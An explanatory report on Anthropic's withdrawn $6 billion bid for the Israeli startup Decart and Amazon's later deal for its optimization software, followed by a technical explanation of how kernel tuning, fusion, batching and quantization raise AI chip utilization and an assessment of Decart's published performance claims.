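# Anthropic's abandoned $6 billion bid for Decart AI

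## The two companies and the course of the bid

On 8 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had dropped its plan to buy Decart, an Israeli startup whose software gets more work out of AI chips. The price under discussion was about $6 billion, far more than Anthropic had ever paid for a company. Anthropic pulled out after finishing due diligence, the inspection a buyer makes before committing to a purchase. Both companies declined to comment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart*. Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously because the talks were private, and one of them thought the companies might still cooperate in some other form, according to Ynetnews' *Anthropic walks away from $6 billion deal*. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) explained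 that Anthropic could, for example, become a customer of Decart or an investor in it.

Within weeks, on 23 November, Amazon announced that it would buy Decart's optimization technology and hire its founders and their team, for a reported $7.5 billion.

### Anthropic

Anthropic develops large language models and sells access to them to businesses and the public. In its last funding round before the Decart talks, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic 放弃 60 亿美元收购 Decart 交易* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界. It was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO). On 1 June it had confidentially filed an S-1 with the US securities regulator, setting out its finances and risks for future shareholders. In *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*, published in the Swedish business paper Realtid, Colliander (2026) wrote that Anthropic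 was aiming to list in October and that investors were talking of a valuation around $2 trillion.

Six billion dollars is about 0.6% of $965 billion, so Anthropic could afford Decart, but the purchase would have been unusual for the company. Anthropic had bought Bun, a coding tool, and Vercept, a startup working on AI that operates a computer. Decart would have cost fifteen times as much as Anthropic's largest known deal, which, as Colliander noted, was $400 million for a team of fewer than ten people.

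### Decart

Dean Leitersdorf, Moshe Shalev and Orian Leitersdorf founded Decart in 2023. Shalev grew up in a Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) household, volunteered for the army at 23 and spent 13 years in Unit 8200, Israel's technical intelligence corps, where he built and led large AI infrastructure projects. According to Contrary Research, he met Dean Leitersdorf in the unit in 2021. Dean Leitersdorf became Decart's chief executive and Shalev its head of product.

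Orian, Dean's younger brother, is the chief scientist. He earned his doctorate at 22, breaking his brother's record as the youngest person to do so at the Technion, Israel's technical university. He was still serving in the army when Decart started, and the company did not at first disclose his name, according to NEWSru.co.il's *TheMarker* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a profile in the Israeli newspaper TheMarker. That may be why many reports on the bid list only two founders. According to the same profile, Decart is an unusually intense place to work and rented 34 apartments near its office for employees and their families.

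Decart is small for its price. 金融界 reported that it had a little over a hundred employees in Tel Aviv, San Francisco and New York, though Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) mentions "hundreds of employees".

Until 2026 the public knew Decart mainly for its own AI models. In October 2024 it demonstrated Oasis, a world model. World models generate an environment, usually as video, that responds to what a user or robot does. Later versions of Oasis simulate surroundings for training robots and self-driving systems. A second model, Lucy, alters live video, for example to show a shopper wearing a dress she has not bought. When a reporter from Fortune (2025) visited, Dean Leitersdorf used Decart's software to turn his own video feed into a zombie scene and a steampunk one. "We're here to build a billion-user consumer app," he told the magazine, and he wanted Decart to become a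 trillion-dollar company. According to TheMarker, he had also said that he did not want to build another company to sell.

The buyers were mainly interested in the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), software that Decart sells alongside its models for running and training models more cheaply on Nvidia, Google and Amazon Trainium chips. TheMarker judged that DOS was probably what interested Anthropic most, and noted that it had earned money almost from the company's first days. Colliander also read the bid as an attempt to lower the cost of serving customers rather than to enter a new product line. Neither had this from Anthropic. But *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported in August that Decart's staff would join Anthropic's inference and performance division, which would be an odd placement if Anthropic wanted them for their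 video models. Amazon's decision in November to leave Lucy and Oasis out of its purchase, reported by Deutscher (2026) in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, is clearer evidence of what the buyers wanted.

### Why chip time costs so much

A model like Claude is a very large collection of numbers, and the chips that run it mostly multiply and add with those numbers. Training sets the numbers. The developer runs large amounts of data through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a leading model, this can take thousands of chips weeks or months.

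Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the chips have to repeat the model's calculations for every token. A single answer costs little. But unlike a training run, which ends, inference is a constant expense for a company with millions of users, and the bill rises with every customer it gains.

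Training and inference need the same scarce, expensive hardware. Whoever owns or rents a chip pays for its time even while it waits for data from memory, so software that cuts the waiting lowers the cost of both kinds of work without new chips. 金融界 put Anthropic's yearly spending on data centers and processors in the tens of billions of dollars. The company was also short of capacity, so greater efficiency could have let it serve more customers with the machines it already had.

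### The stages of an acquisition

Buying a company usually takes five steps.

1. Talks: the two sides explore whether they want a deal and at roughly what price.
2. Letter of intent: they sign a preliminary document that sets out the terms, mostly without binding either of them to complete the purchase.
3. Due diligence: the buyer inspects the company's technology, contracts, finances and legal position.
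4. Signing: both sides sign the final agreement and are then bound by it, subject to the conditions it lists.
5. Closing: regulators give any approval the deal needs, the buyer pays, and ownership changes hands.

The steps overlap in practice, since lawyers often draft the final agreement during the inspection. Anthropic's bid ended between the third step and the fourth. Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* reports that the two companies had signed a letter of intent and that Anthropic had completed its inspection. The inspection is better attested, because Globes credits Bloomberg for both claims, but The Jerusalem Post's account of the same Bloomberg story mentions the inspection and not the letter. With or without a letter, there was no final agreement to break, and 金融界 estimated that leaving cost Anthropic almost no cash.

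Amazon has got one step further by signing a deal, but the deal has not closed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor* lists regulatory approval among the conditions in Amazon's announcement, and Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, described the deal as still awaiting clearance on 30 November.

### Timeline, May to November 2026

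- 18 May: Decart announces a $300 million funding round, which values it at nearly $4 billion; Decart names Radical Ventures as the lead investor, Nvidia as a new one and Amazon as a "strategic" customer.
- 1 June: Anthropic confidentially files its S-1.
- 13 August: Fortune carries Bloomberg's first story on the bid, by Doan, Gould and colleagues (2026), *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*.
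- 14 August: Amazon is weighing a bid of its own, according to an investor news item, Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026).
- Mid-August: Anthropic and Decart are exchanging advanced drafts of an agreement, according to Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal*.
- 8 September: Bloomberg reports that Anthropic has withdrawn.
- Late September: Amazon and Decart begin negotiating, if Globes was right in November that they had needed two months.
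- 12 October: the trade press picks up reports that Amazon may pay about $7 billion, among them Berthiaume (2026), in *Amazon reportedly seeking $7B purchase of AI start-up Decart*.
- 23 November: Amazon announces that it will buy the technology behind DOS and take on Decart's founders, researchers and engineers.

News that the Anthropic talks had ended came 26 days after the first story about them. 金融界 therefore wrote of an engagement of less than four weeks, while Globes called the negotiations "protracted". 金融界's figure covers only the time the talks were public. They had begun before 13 August, but how long before is unknown.

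### What rests on unnamed sources

Almost everything known about the Anthropic talks, including the price, the letter of intent and the due diligence, comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic declined to comment in August and again in September. Decart did not respond in August and declined to comment in September.

The number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is. The Israeli, Swedish and Chinese reports on the withdrawal all retell Bloomberg's reporting, so they are not independent evidence. The August reports are a little less uniform in their sources. *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) credits the news to Reuters, but it is not clear whether Reuters had informants of its own.

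Calcalist had its own sources, who described a different deal. It reported a price of $7 billion, compared with Bloomberg's $6 billion, and said the parties were close to signing. The Jerusalem Post, following Bloomberg, called the talks early in a report published within days of Calcalist's. Both accounts could be partly right if the talks moved fast. The sources may also have been on different sides of the negotiation. People close to a seller have an obvious reason to make a high offer sound nearly settled while other buyers are still interested, and the August coverage gives little indication of who the sources were.

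Later events support the main points of Bloomberg's account. Anthropic did not buy Decart, and a price of about $6 billion is plausible because Amazon then agreed to take the company's technology and staff for a reported $7.5 billion. Later events neither confirm nor contradict the other details, such as who offered what and how close the parties came to signing.

The November deal finally brought a public statement, with named executives on both sides, but Amazon gave no price. *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) attributes the $7.5 billion figure to "a person familiar with the matter" who spoke to Bloomberg.

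## How software gets more work out of an AI chip

An AI chip has thousands of small circuits that multiply and add numbers, and a memory that holds the model. The circuits can't use a number until it arrives from the memory, which is slower than they are. When a model writes an answer for a single user, a modern chip could finish the calculations hundreds of times faster than the data arrives, so the circuits are idle most of the time.

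Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of chip designs, puts one 64-bit fetch from memory outside the processor at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. The review concludes that memory, not arithmetic, limits how fast language models run. Most software that speeds up AI chips therefore either moves less data or keeps the circuits busy while data is on its way.

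### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the best speed a program could reach on a given chip with a formula called the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

- Attainable speed is the largest number of operations per second the program could perform on that chip. An operation is one multiplication or one addition.
- Peak speed is the number of operations per second the circuits perform when they never have to wait.
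- Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between the memory and the circuits.
- Operations per byte is the amount of calculation the program does for each byte it moves.

The "min" means the smaller of the two values. On a graph, attainable speed rises linearly with operations per byte, then goes flat at the peak speed, forming the outline of a roof. The corner is where operations per byte equal peak speed divided by bandwidth. A program to the left of the corner is memory-bound and would not run faster with faster circuits, while one to the right is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the program reaches.

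The ideas behind the roofline model go back to the 1980s, and Williams and colleagues named it in 2009, according to *Automatic Loop Kernel Analysis and Performance Modeling With Kerncraft* (2015). Its estimate of performance is optimistic by design, so a real program can fall short of it but cannot exceed it.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one chip

For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 2,307 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a bandwidth of 7,380 GB per second and 192 GiB (about 206 GB) of memory for the TPU7x, the first chip of Google's Ironwood generation. The corner of the chip's roofline is at about 313 operations per byte.

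Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. At 2 bytes each they fill 140 GB, far too much for the small, fast memory beside the circuits. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the chip has to read all 140 GB from main memory at each generation step:

140 GB ÷ 7,380 GB per second ≈ 0.019 seconds

A step therefore takes at least 19 milliseconds, and one user gets at most 53 tokens per second. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in total. At peak speed the chip would finish them in 0.06 milliseconds, so utilization is about 0.3%.

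Other chips are similarly limited. Nvidia lists 64 TB per second for a system of eight Blackwell chips, or 8 TB per second each, so one chip would need 17.5 milliseconds for the same step. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives 4.9 TB per second for Trainium3, which would need 29 milliseconds.

The chip has the user's whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens together, so a single read of the parameters serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. This phase is usually limited by the chip's computing speed. The chip waits for data mainly while writing the answer, because each token depends on the one before.

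### Serving many users at once

The remedy is batching, in which the chip generates the next token for many users in the same step. With *B* users, the chip does *B* times as many operations but still reads the parameters only once, so the program does about *B* operations per byte. On the Ironwood chip, calculation would become the limit at about 313 users. Extra users add almost no time to the step until that point, after which each one lengthens it. *All About Rooflines*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, derives a threshold of 240 for an older Google chip and about 300 for Nvidia's H100.

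In practice, memory runs out much earlier. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 1.3 GB per user for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000.

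How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the minimum step time for small batches as the total size of the parameters and all the caches, divided by the memory bandwidth. The following results apply this formula to the Ironwood chip and conversations of about 4,000 tokens.

| Users | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
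|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 19 ms | 52 | 52 |
| 8 | 151 GB | 20 ms | 392 | 49 |
| 16 | 161 GB | 22 ms | 731 | 46 |
| 48 | 204 GB | 28 ms | 1,733 | 36 |

With 48 users, the memory is full. Total output is 33 times what it was for one user, but each user's answer appears about a third more slowly. Utilization is still only about 10%.

Adding chips helps more than proportionally, because the chips can share one copy of the parameters and use the freed space for caches. Four Ironwood chips have room for 313 such users, and each chip could produce about 4,100 tokens per second, ignoring the time the chips need to exchange results. Utilization would still be only about 25%, because the chips would now spend most of each step (14 of 19 milliseconds) reading caches rather than parameters. Each additional user adds another cache to read, so batching never makes that part of the work compute-bound.

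### Cost per token

Faster output matters commercially because of a simple division:

cost per token = price of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per hour

The cost of a token falls by a factor of 33 from the first row of the table to the last, whatever the chip costs to rent. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports measured speeds for a smaller case, a model with about 7 billion parameters on an H100 rented at $3.50 an hour. One user received a token every 11.78 milliseconds, or about 306,000 an hour, which comes to $11.45 per million tokens. With four users, the chip produced four tokens every 14.75 milliseconds, and the cost fell to $3.59 per million. These costs assume the chip is busy for the whole hour, so a company that keeps spare chips for peak demand pays more per token.

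Software can lower the cost by raising the number of tokens per hour, or by making a cheaper chip good enough for the job.

### Kernel tuning

Decart has not explained in detail how DOS works. But Deutscher found in the company's publications that DOS tunes kernels and includes "proprietary compilers", and that a model Decart built with it uses kernel fusion. These are all established techniques.

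A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of a neural network in parallel across a chip. Most language models rely on the same few kinds, according to *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026): matrix multiplication, attention (the step that relates each token to the earlier ones), routing tokens to specialized parts of a model, and choosing the next token. These kernels account for most of the running time, so speeding them up speeds up the model.

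The same operation can be written in many ways that give the same result at very different speeds. An engineer has to choose how large the blocks of work should be, which core gets which block, and how early to request the next data. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) shows how a poor choice wastes time. If a kernel divides its work into nine blocks on a chip with four cores, the cores do four blocks, then four more, then one, which leaves three cores idle in the last round. The job takes three rounds, but an even split would have taken the equivalent of two and a quarter.

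Chen measured how close two Nvidia chips came to the speed their memory allows when serving one user. The inexpensive L4 reached 81%, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%, taking 14.83 milliseconds for a step that should have taken about 4. Chen attributes the delay to the time the computer's main processor needs to start each kernel, and tested this by recording the whole sequence of kernels and replaying it as a unit. The step time fell to 11.78 milliseconds. This confirms that starting kernels one by one slows the step, but replaying them as a unit removed only about 3 of the nearly 11 extra milliseconds, so most of the delay must have other causes.

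FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, is the best-known example of tuning. Ordinary attention builds a table with an entry for every pair of tokens and writes it to memory. FlashAttention processes the table in small tiles held next to the chip's circuits and keeps only running totals, so it never writes the full table to memory.

Software optimizations for AI chips quickly become outdated. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but their units for calculating exponentials improved less. Attention needs both, so exponentials became the bottleneck. The fourth version of FlashAttention replaces the chip's own exponential function with a polynomial approximation and rearranges the other calculations so that more steps run at the same time. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) compared the third and fourth versions in a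 simulation of a Blackwell chip. The third version, designed for the previous generation of chips, performed worse even after the researchers had adapted it to Blackwell's new instructions.

The best existing kernels are hard to improve. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on the fourth version of FlashAttention by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases, though one type of calculation became slightly slower. Two of the three researchers work at Meta and the third at Colfax, a firm that specializes in such code. According to *AVO* (2026), improving these kernels takes deep knowledge of the hardware, a broad search through possible designs, and many rounds of measuring and debugging. Few engineers can do this, which is one reason a company might buy a whole team of them.

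### Kernel fusion

Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one, so that intermediate results do not have to travel to memory and back. Suppose a model multiplies every number in a long list by a constant, adds another constant, and replaces negative results with zero. With three separate kernels:

1. The first reads the list from memory, multiplies, and writes the results back.
2. The second reads those results, adds, and writes.
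3. The third reads again, replaces the negative numbers, and writes.

Run separately, the three operations make six passes over memory. A fused kernel needs two, because it reads each number once, performs all three operations while the number is next to the circuits, and writes only the final result. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the chip now does three times as many operations per byte. Since this work is strongly memory-bound, it finishes in about a third of the time. For a 1 GB list on the Ironwood chip, the time would fall from 0.8 to 0.27 milliseconds.

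Real programs save less, because much of their work is already fused or compute-bound. In tests reported in *FlashFuser* (2025), kernels from PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, moved 2.4 times as much data to and from main memory as fused ones. Fusion also reduces the number of kernels to start.

Standard compilers fuse only small groups of neighboring operations, according to *MPK* (2025), but some researchers have fused an entire model into a single "megakernel". *Fleet* (2026) reports that one written for a small Llama model reached 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth with a single user. Chen measured 27% with ordinary kernels, though on a different model. Compiler-generated megakernels ranged from no faster than leading serving software to 1.7 times as fast.

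Fusing all of a model's operations is not always best, because the operations in a fused kernel have to share one layout of work across the cores, even if each would run faster with its own. Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan (2026), in *One Megakernel is Not Enough*, tested three models at Nvidia and found that the best number of megakernels ranged from zero to four, depending on the model and the number of requests in a batch. The best design may therefore change as traffic rises and falls.

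### Compilers and different chips

Engineers cannot write every kernel by hand for every chip, so they use compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler starts from a graph of the model's operations, merges those that can share a kernel, and decides how large the blocks of data should be and where in the chip's memories to put them. A good compiler lets a company move a model from one maker's chips to another's without rewriting it, so the company can use whichever chip is cheapest or available.

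Chips differ in more than speed. An Ironwood chip has two halves, each with its own main memory, and Google Cloud advises programmers to adjust the size of its fast on-chip memory for each kernel. The ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth also varies. *GQLA* (2026) puts the corner of the roofline at about 295 operations per byte for Nvidia's H800 and 31 for the H20, a version with far less computing power because of US export rules. A program tuned for the H800 would be compute-bound on the H20 and leave some of its memory bandwidth unused.

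Even between successive chips from one maker, the corner can move in different directions for different number formats. Based on AWS's published figures, it fell from about 230 operations per byte on Trainium2 to 137 on Trainium3 for 16-bit numbers, but rose from about 450 to 510 for 8-bit numbers.

Some methods hardly transfer at all. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes an attempt to run a megakernel on an Apple chip, whose public programming tools offer no way to make all the cores wait for one another mid-kernel. The experiment covered only one part of one model, so it is weak evidence about Apple chips in general. New models can cause similar problems on familiar hardware. Chen could not use the standard kernel from FlashInfer, a popular library, for his main test model because FlashInfer did not support the way that model groups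 its attention calculations.

Tuning is continual because every new chip and many new models make part of the earlier work obsolete. A company that uses chips from several makers has to repeat the work for each maker's chips.

### Lower-precision numbers

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software picks a common scale for a group of parameters, divides each parameter by it and rounds the result to a whole number. If the values lie between −0.7 and 0.7, a scale of 0.1 turns them into whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit into 4 bits. A parameter of 0.34 becomes 3, which the chip later reads as 0.30, so saving space introduces an error of 0.04.

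Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 70 GB, and using 4 bits shrinks it to 35 GB. The minimum time per step on the Ironwood chip falls from 19 milliseconds to 9.5 and then 4.7. Smaller parameters also leave memory free for more users. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for Llama 3 70B on an older Google chip, going from 16 to 4 bits raises the number of requests each chip can answer more than sixfold, from 0.27 to 1.72 per second. Real figures would probably be about half as high, according to the textbook.

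Accuracy limits how far a model's numbers can be rounded. Parameters tolerate rounding well. Patel and Singh cite GPTQ, a method that stores them in 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy and needs only a few hours of chip time for a very large model. Activations, the model's intermediate results, are harder to round. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are about a hundred times larger than the rest. If the rounding scale covers these outliers, nearly all the ordinary values round to zero or one, and the model's answers get much worse. One remedy keeps the outliers at higher precision. Another, SmoothQuant, shifts part of their size into the parameters, which are easier to round. Both add work, and a company still has to check the quantized model on its own tasks, because the average error can be small even when the error on a particular kind of question is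 large.

The gain in speed can also be smaller than expected. Chen ran a model on the L4 chip in its original 16-bit form and with three 4-bit methods. The original took 62.32 milliseconds per token, and the 4-bit methods should have made the model almost four times as fast.

| 4-bit method | Time per token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes | 59.36 ms | 1.05 |
| AWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.24 ms | 1.38 |
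| ExLlamaV2 | 17.36 ms | 3.59 |

The first method converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying, which cancels most of the gain. Marlin's kernels were written for an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, whereas ExLlamaV2 has kernels tuned for the L4's generation. So achieving a theoretical saving in practice can depend almost entirely on the quality of the kernels.

Software can also make a cheaper chip competitive. At the $0.30 an hour that Chen gives for the L4, the fastest version costs about $1.45 per million tokens, roughly an eighth of the cost on an H100 with one user (Chen's own estimate is a sixth). The comparison favors the L4 because the H100 ran the model at full 16-bit precision and is most economical with large batches.

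### Overlapping communication with calculation

In training, the chips also have to wait for each other. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works through a different share of the data. After each pass, each chip has its own corrections to the parameters, and the chips must average these over the network before continuing.

Suppose calculating the corrections takes 80 milliseconds and exchanging them takes 60. Doing one after the other takes 140 milliseconds. But the corrections become available layer by layer, starting with the model's last layer, so a chip can send the finished ones while it calculates the rest. With perfect overlap, the pass would take 80 milliseconds. How To Scale Your Model explains that, in general, the time lies between the longer of the two tasks and their sum, so overlap can at most double the speed.

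If the exchange takes longer than the calculation, no software can hide all of it. In the textbook's example, where two chips split a single matrix multiplication, the calculation is long enough to hide the exchange only if the model's internal vectors have more than about 8,755 entries. Even a model as large as Llama 3 70B falls slightly short, with 8,192.

Small messages between chips cause a different problem, because each exchange has a minimum delay. On a system of H100 chips, one common way of combining results takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. A model with 80 layers that combines results twice per layer would lose almost 5 milliseconds per token to this delay. The delay hurts inference more than training because inference steps are shorter.

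Compilers often miss chances to overlap communication between chips with calculations. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, Google's compiler, XLA, can miss them too. *MPK* therefore puts the communication inside the megakernel, where the software can schedule it in small pieces alongside the calculations.

### Amdahl's law

A kernel that runs ten times as fast does not make a model run ten times as fast. The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the reason in 1967:

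overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If a kernel takes 30 of every 100 milliseconds and becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3 milliseconds. The other 70 are unchanged, so the total falls to 73 and the program runs 1.37 times as fast. If the kernel took no time, the program would run only 1.43 times as fast.

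In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured these shares in real programs to find out how much AI-written kernels could help. When a 70-billion-parameter language model generated text, 85.9% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned heavily. Only 8.9% went to kernels the researchers thought easy to improve. If those kernels took no time at all, the model would run about 10% faster, but the researchers expected a realistic gain of 1.3%. Programs that recommend products or videos had much more room for improvement because they spent 58.2% of their time in improvable kernels.

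These figures come from one older type of Nvidia chip and one batch size per model. They also leave out further gains from the heavily tuned kernels, although Stashuk and colleagues still found 7% in one of them. Some methods can speed up the largest share of the work directly. If quantization doubled the speed of the work that takes 85.9% of the running time, the whole model would run 1.75 times as fast. For language models, large savings therefore have to come mainly from changing how much data the big kernels move or how many users share each read, rather than from tuning the small kernels.

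*GraniKV* (Jeon and Yoo, 2026) describes one such change. Many requests to a business's chatbot start with the same long instructions, and ordinary software rereads the cache for that shared text for each user. The paper's system can read it once per step for all users. With 16,000 shared tokens, output rose 2.16-fold for a small model on one chip but only 1.57-fold for a larger model spread over four. On four chips, exchanging results took up more of each step, and faster attention does not shorten that part. There was almost no gain when the shared text was short.

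The size of an advertised speedup therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Deutscher reported that Decart claims a hundredfold cost reduction for some neural networks. If the entire reduction came from running faster on the same chip, the software would have to accelerate at least 99% of the original running time. A speedup that large is conceivable for a program that nobody had tuned, or for a chip that had been serving one user at a time, but not for a language model that already runs in large batches on expert-written kernels.

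## What Decart's software is known to do

Most public information about DOS comes from Decart's own posts about its funding and video models. The posts describe the software's parts and methods, but not the test conditions for most of the performance figures.

### The parts of DOS

When Decart announced its May 2026 funding round, it described DOS as covering every stage from designing a model for a particular chip to running it as a product. It released a new version, DOS 2.0, the same day. The software includes kernel tools and Decart's own compilers. It runs on Nvidia's GPUs (the type of chip most AI companies use), Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and customers can add it to their existing systems. Decart offers it for training and inference, and for language models and AI agents as well as video.

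Deutscher could not establish whether Decart's compilers replace the ones that chipmakers supply. The announcement gives no results specific to Google's chips, so there is less evidence for the claim about them than for the claims about Nvidia's chips and Trainium.

Decart released Lucy 2 in early 2026. According to its post *Introducing Lucy 2*, engineers ran small tests to measure how many clock cycles each operation takes on the chip, then designed the model to suit the results. They also used megakernels. An article in Techzine, apparently by Decart's staff, describes a megakernel written to replace the several hundred small kernels that a GPU typically runs. It was written for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

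In July 2026, Decart's *Lucy 2.5* reported deeper kernel fusion and a move to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The model also uses sparse attention, which skips parts of the calculation that contribute little. One of the number formats, NVFP4, is Nvidia's, so at least some of this work was for Nvidia chips.

None of these methods is unique to Decart, so its value depends on how well and how quickly its engineers apply them. Their move to Amazon's Trainium chips is the best public evidence of their speed. Decart ran entirely on Nvidia chips until the summer of 2025, when an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. By December he was demonstrating live video on Trainium at Amazon's re:Invent conference.

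Orian Leitersdorf explained the changes in a talk at the same event, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript, *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*. A Trainium chip has a few large cores, each with its own large, fast memory, so Decart could keep a model's intermediate results there instead of sending them to main memory. Separate circuits exchange data with other chips, which let the engineers make the chip communicate and calculate at the same time. They programmed these steps in Amazon's low-level language for the chip.

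### Oasis and Lucy as evidence

Outsiders can watch Decart's video models run. The first version of Oasis ran on Nvidia H100 chips and generated a game resembling Minecraft frame by frame in response to the player's keystrokes. According to Contrary Research, it drew a million users in about three days. Oasis 2.0, released in September 2025, restyled Minecraft worlds at 1080p and 30 frames per second. Lucy 2 and Lucy 2.5 edit live video at the same resolution and frame rate. By May 2026, Lucy 2 was running on Trainium3 chips, and Decart said Lucy responded in under 30 milliseconds.

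Live video is demanding because a late frame is useless. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Orian Leitersdorf said that an ordinary video model takes two to three minutes to make a ten-second clip, which is 12 to 18 times too slow for live use. An ordinary model can also work on the whole clip at once, while a live model has to finish each frame before the next arrives. Lucy is a diffusion model, so it makes each frame by starting with random noise and running the whole network several times to clean it up.

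A rough calculation shows how much utilization matters. Decart's openly available model *Lucy Edit Dev* has 5 billion parameters. Suppose a model of that size splits a 1080p frame into about 2,000 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and makes three passes over them. At two operations per parameter for each token in each pass, it needs about 60 trillion operations per frame. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives Trainium3 a peak of 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

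- At peak speed, a frame takes 24 milliseconds.
- At 80% utilization, it takes 30 milliseconds, just in time.
- At 40% utilization, it takes 60 milliseconds, and the stream falls behind.

The example leaves out attention and the conversion of pixels into tokens and back, and the real model may be larger. But it shows how doubling utilization can make one chip enough for a live stream.

Decart's frame rates don't measure how long a viewer waits. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) points out that a system with several frames in progress can deliver them at a steady rate even if each one takes a long time. The camera, video compression and display add delays, and Decart has not published the total time between a person's movement and its appearance on the screen.

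The demonstrations also had limits. Dean Leitersdorf's five-minute appearance at re:Invent had 16 backup systems, and Orian's video was choppy, which he blamed on the Wi-Fi. Oasis 3, a driving simulator released in June 2026, had worse problems. Contrary Research describes tests in which a New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city, the controls lagged, and cars passed through objects. These are faults in the model rather than in DOS. The demonstrations show that Decart can generate high-definition video live, but not how many chips each stream needs, so they are weak evidence about cost.

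### The performance claims

Decart's earliest known claim is that its platform made training ten times as efficient. The company presented the platform soon after its founding in late 2023, according to *שנתיים אחרי שנבחר ל-30Under30* (זהוראי, 2026), an article for Forbes Israel. The main Trainium figures come from Dean Leitersdorf's statement on a customer page of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Amazon repeated the speed and cost figures when it launched Trainium3 in December 2025.

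| Date | Claim | Workload | Compared with | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2024 | Training 10 times as efficient | Large models | Not specified | Decart, as retold by זהוראי |
| Before August 2026 | Under $0.25 an hour | Video generation on GPUs | Hundreds or thousands of dollars an hour | Decart's engineers, cited by Contrary Research |
| December 2025 | Up to 4 times the frames at half the cost; 10 ms delay instead of 40 | Live video on Trainium3 | Unnamed "top GPUs" | Dean Leitersdorf, on AWS's page |
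| December 2025 | 80% utilization | Training video models on Trainium3 | The chip's peak speed | Orian Leitersdorf, transcribed by Kazuya |
| May 2026 | Over 80% utilization | Lucy 2 | The chip's peak speed | Nafea Bshara of Amazon, quoted by Decart |
| May 2026 | Over 100 times the cost efficiency; 8 times the speed | Live AI | Speed: "any comparable system" on equal hardware; cost: not specified | Decart |
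| May 2026 | Over 1,600 tokens per second | Language-model agents | Industry average of about 200 | Decart |
| May 2026 | Up to 100 frames per second | Full-HD video | Not specified | Decart |
| July 2026 | Up to 4 times the speed | Compute-bound operations in Lucy 2.5 | Not specified | Decart |

None of the figures comes from an independent tester. All except Bshara's come from Decart. Bshara leads Annapurna Labs, which designs Trainium, so he was speaking for a customer that also wanted to promote its own chip.

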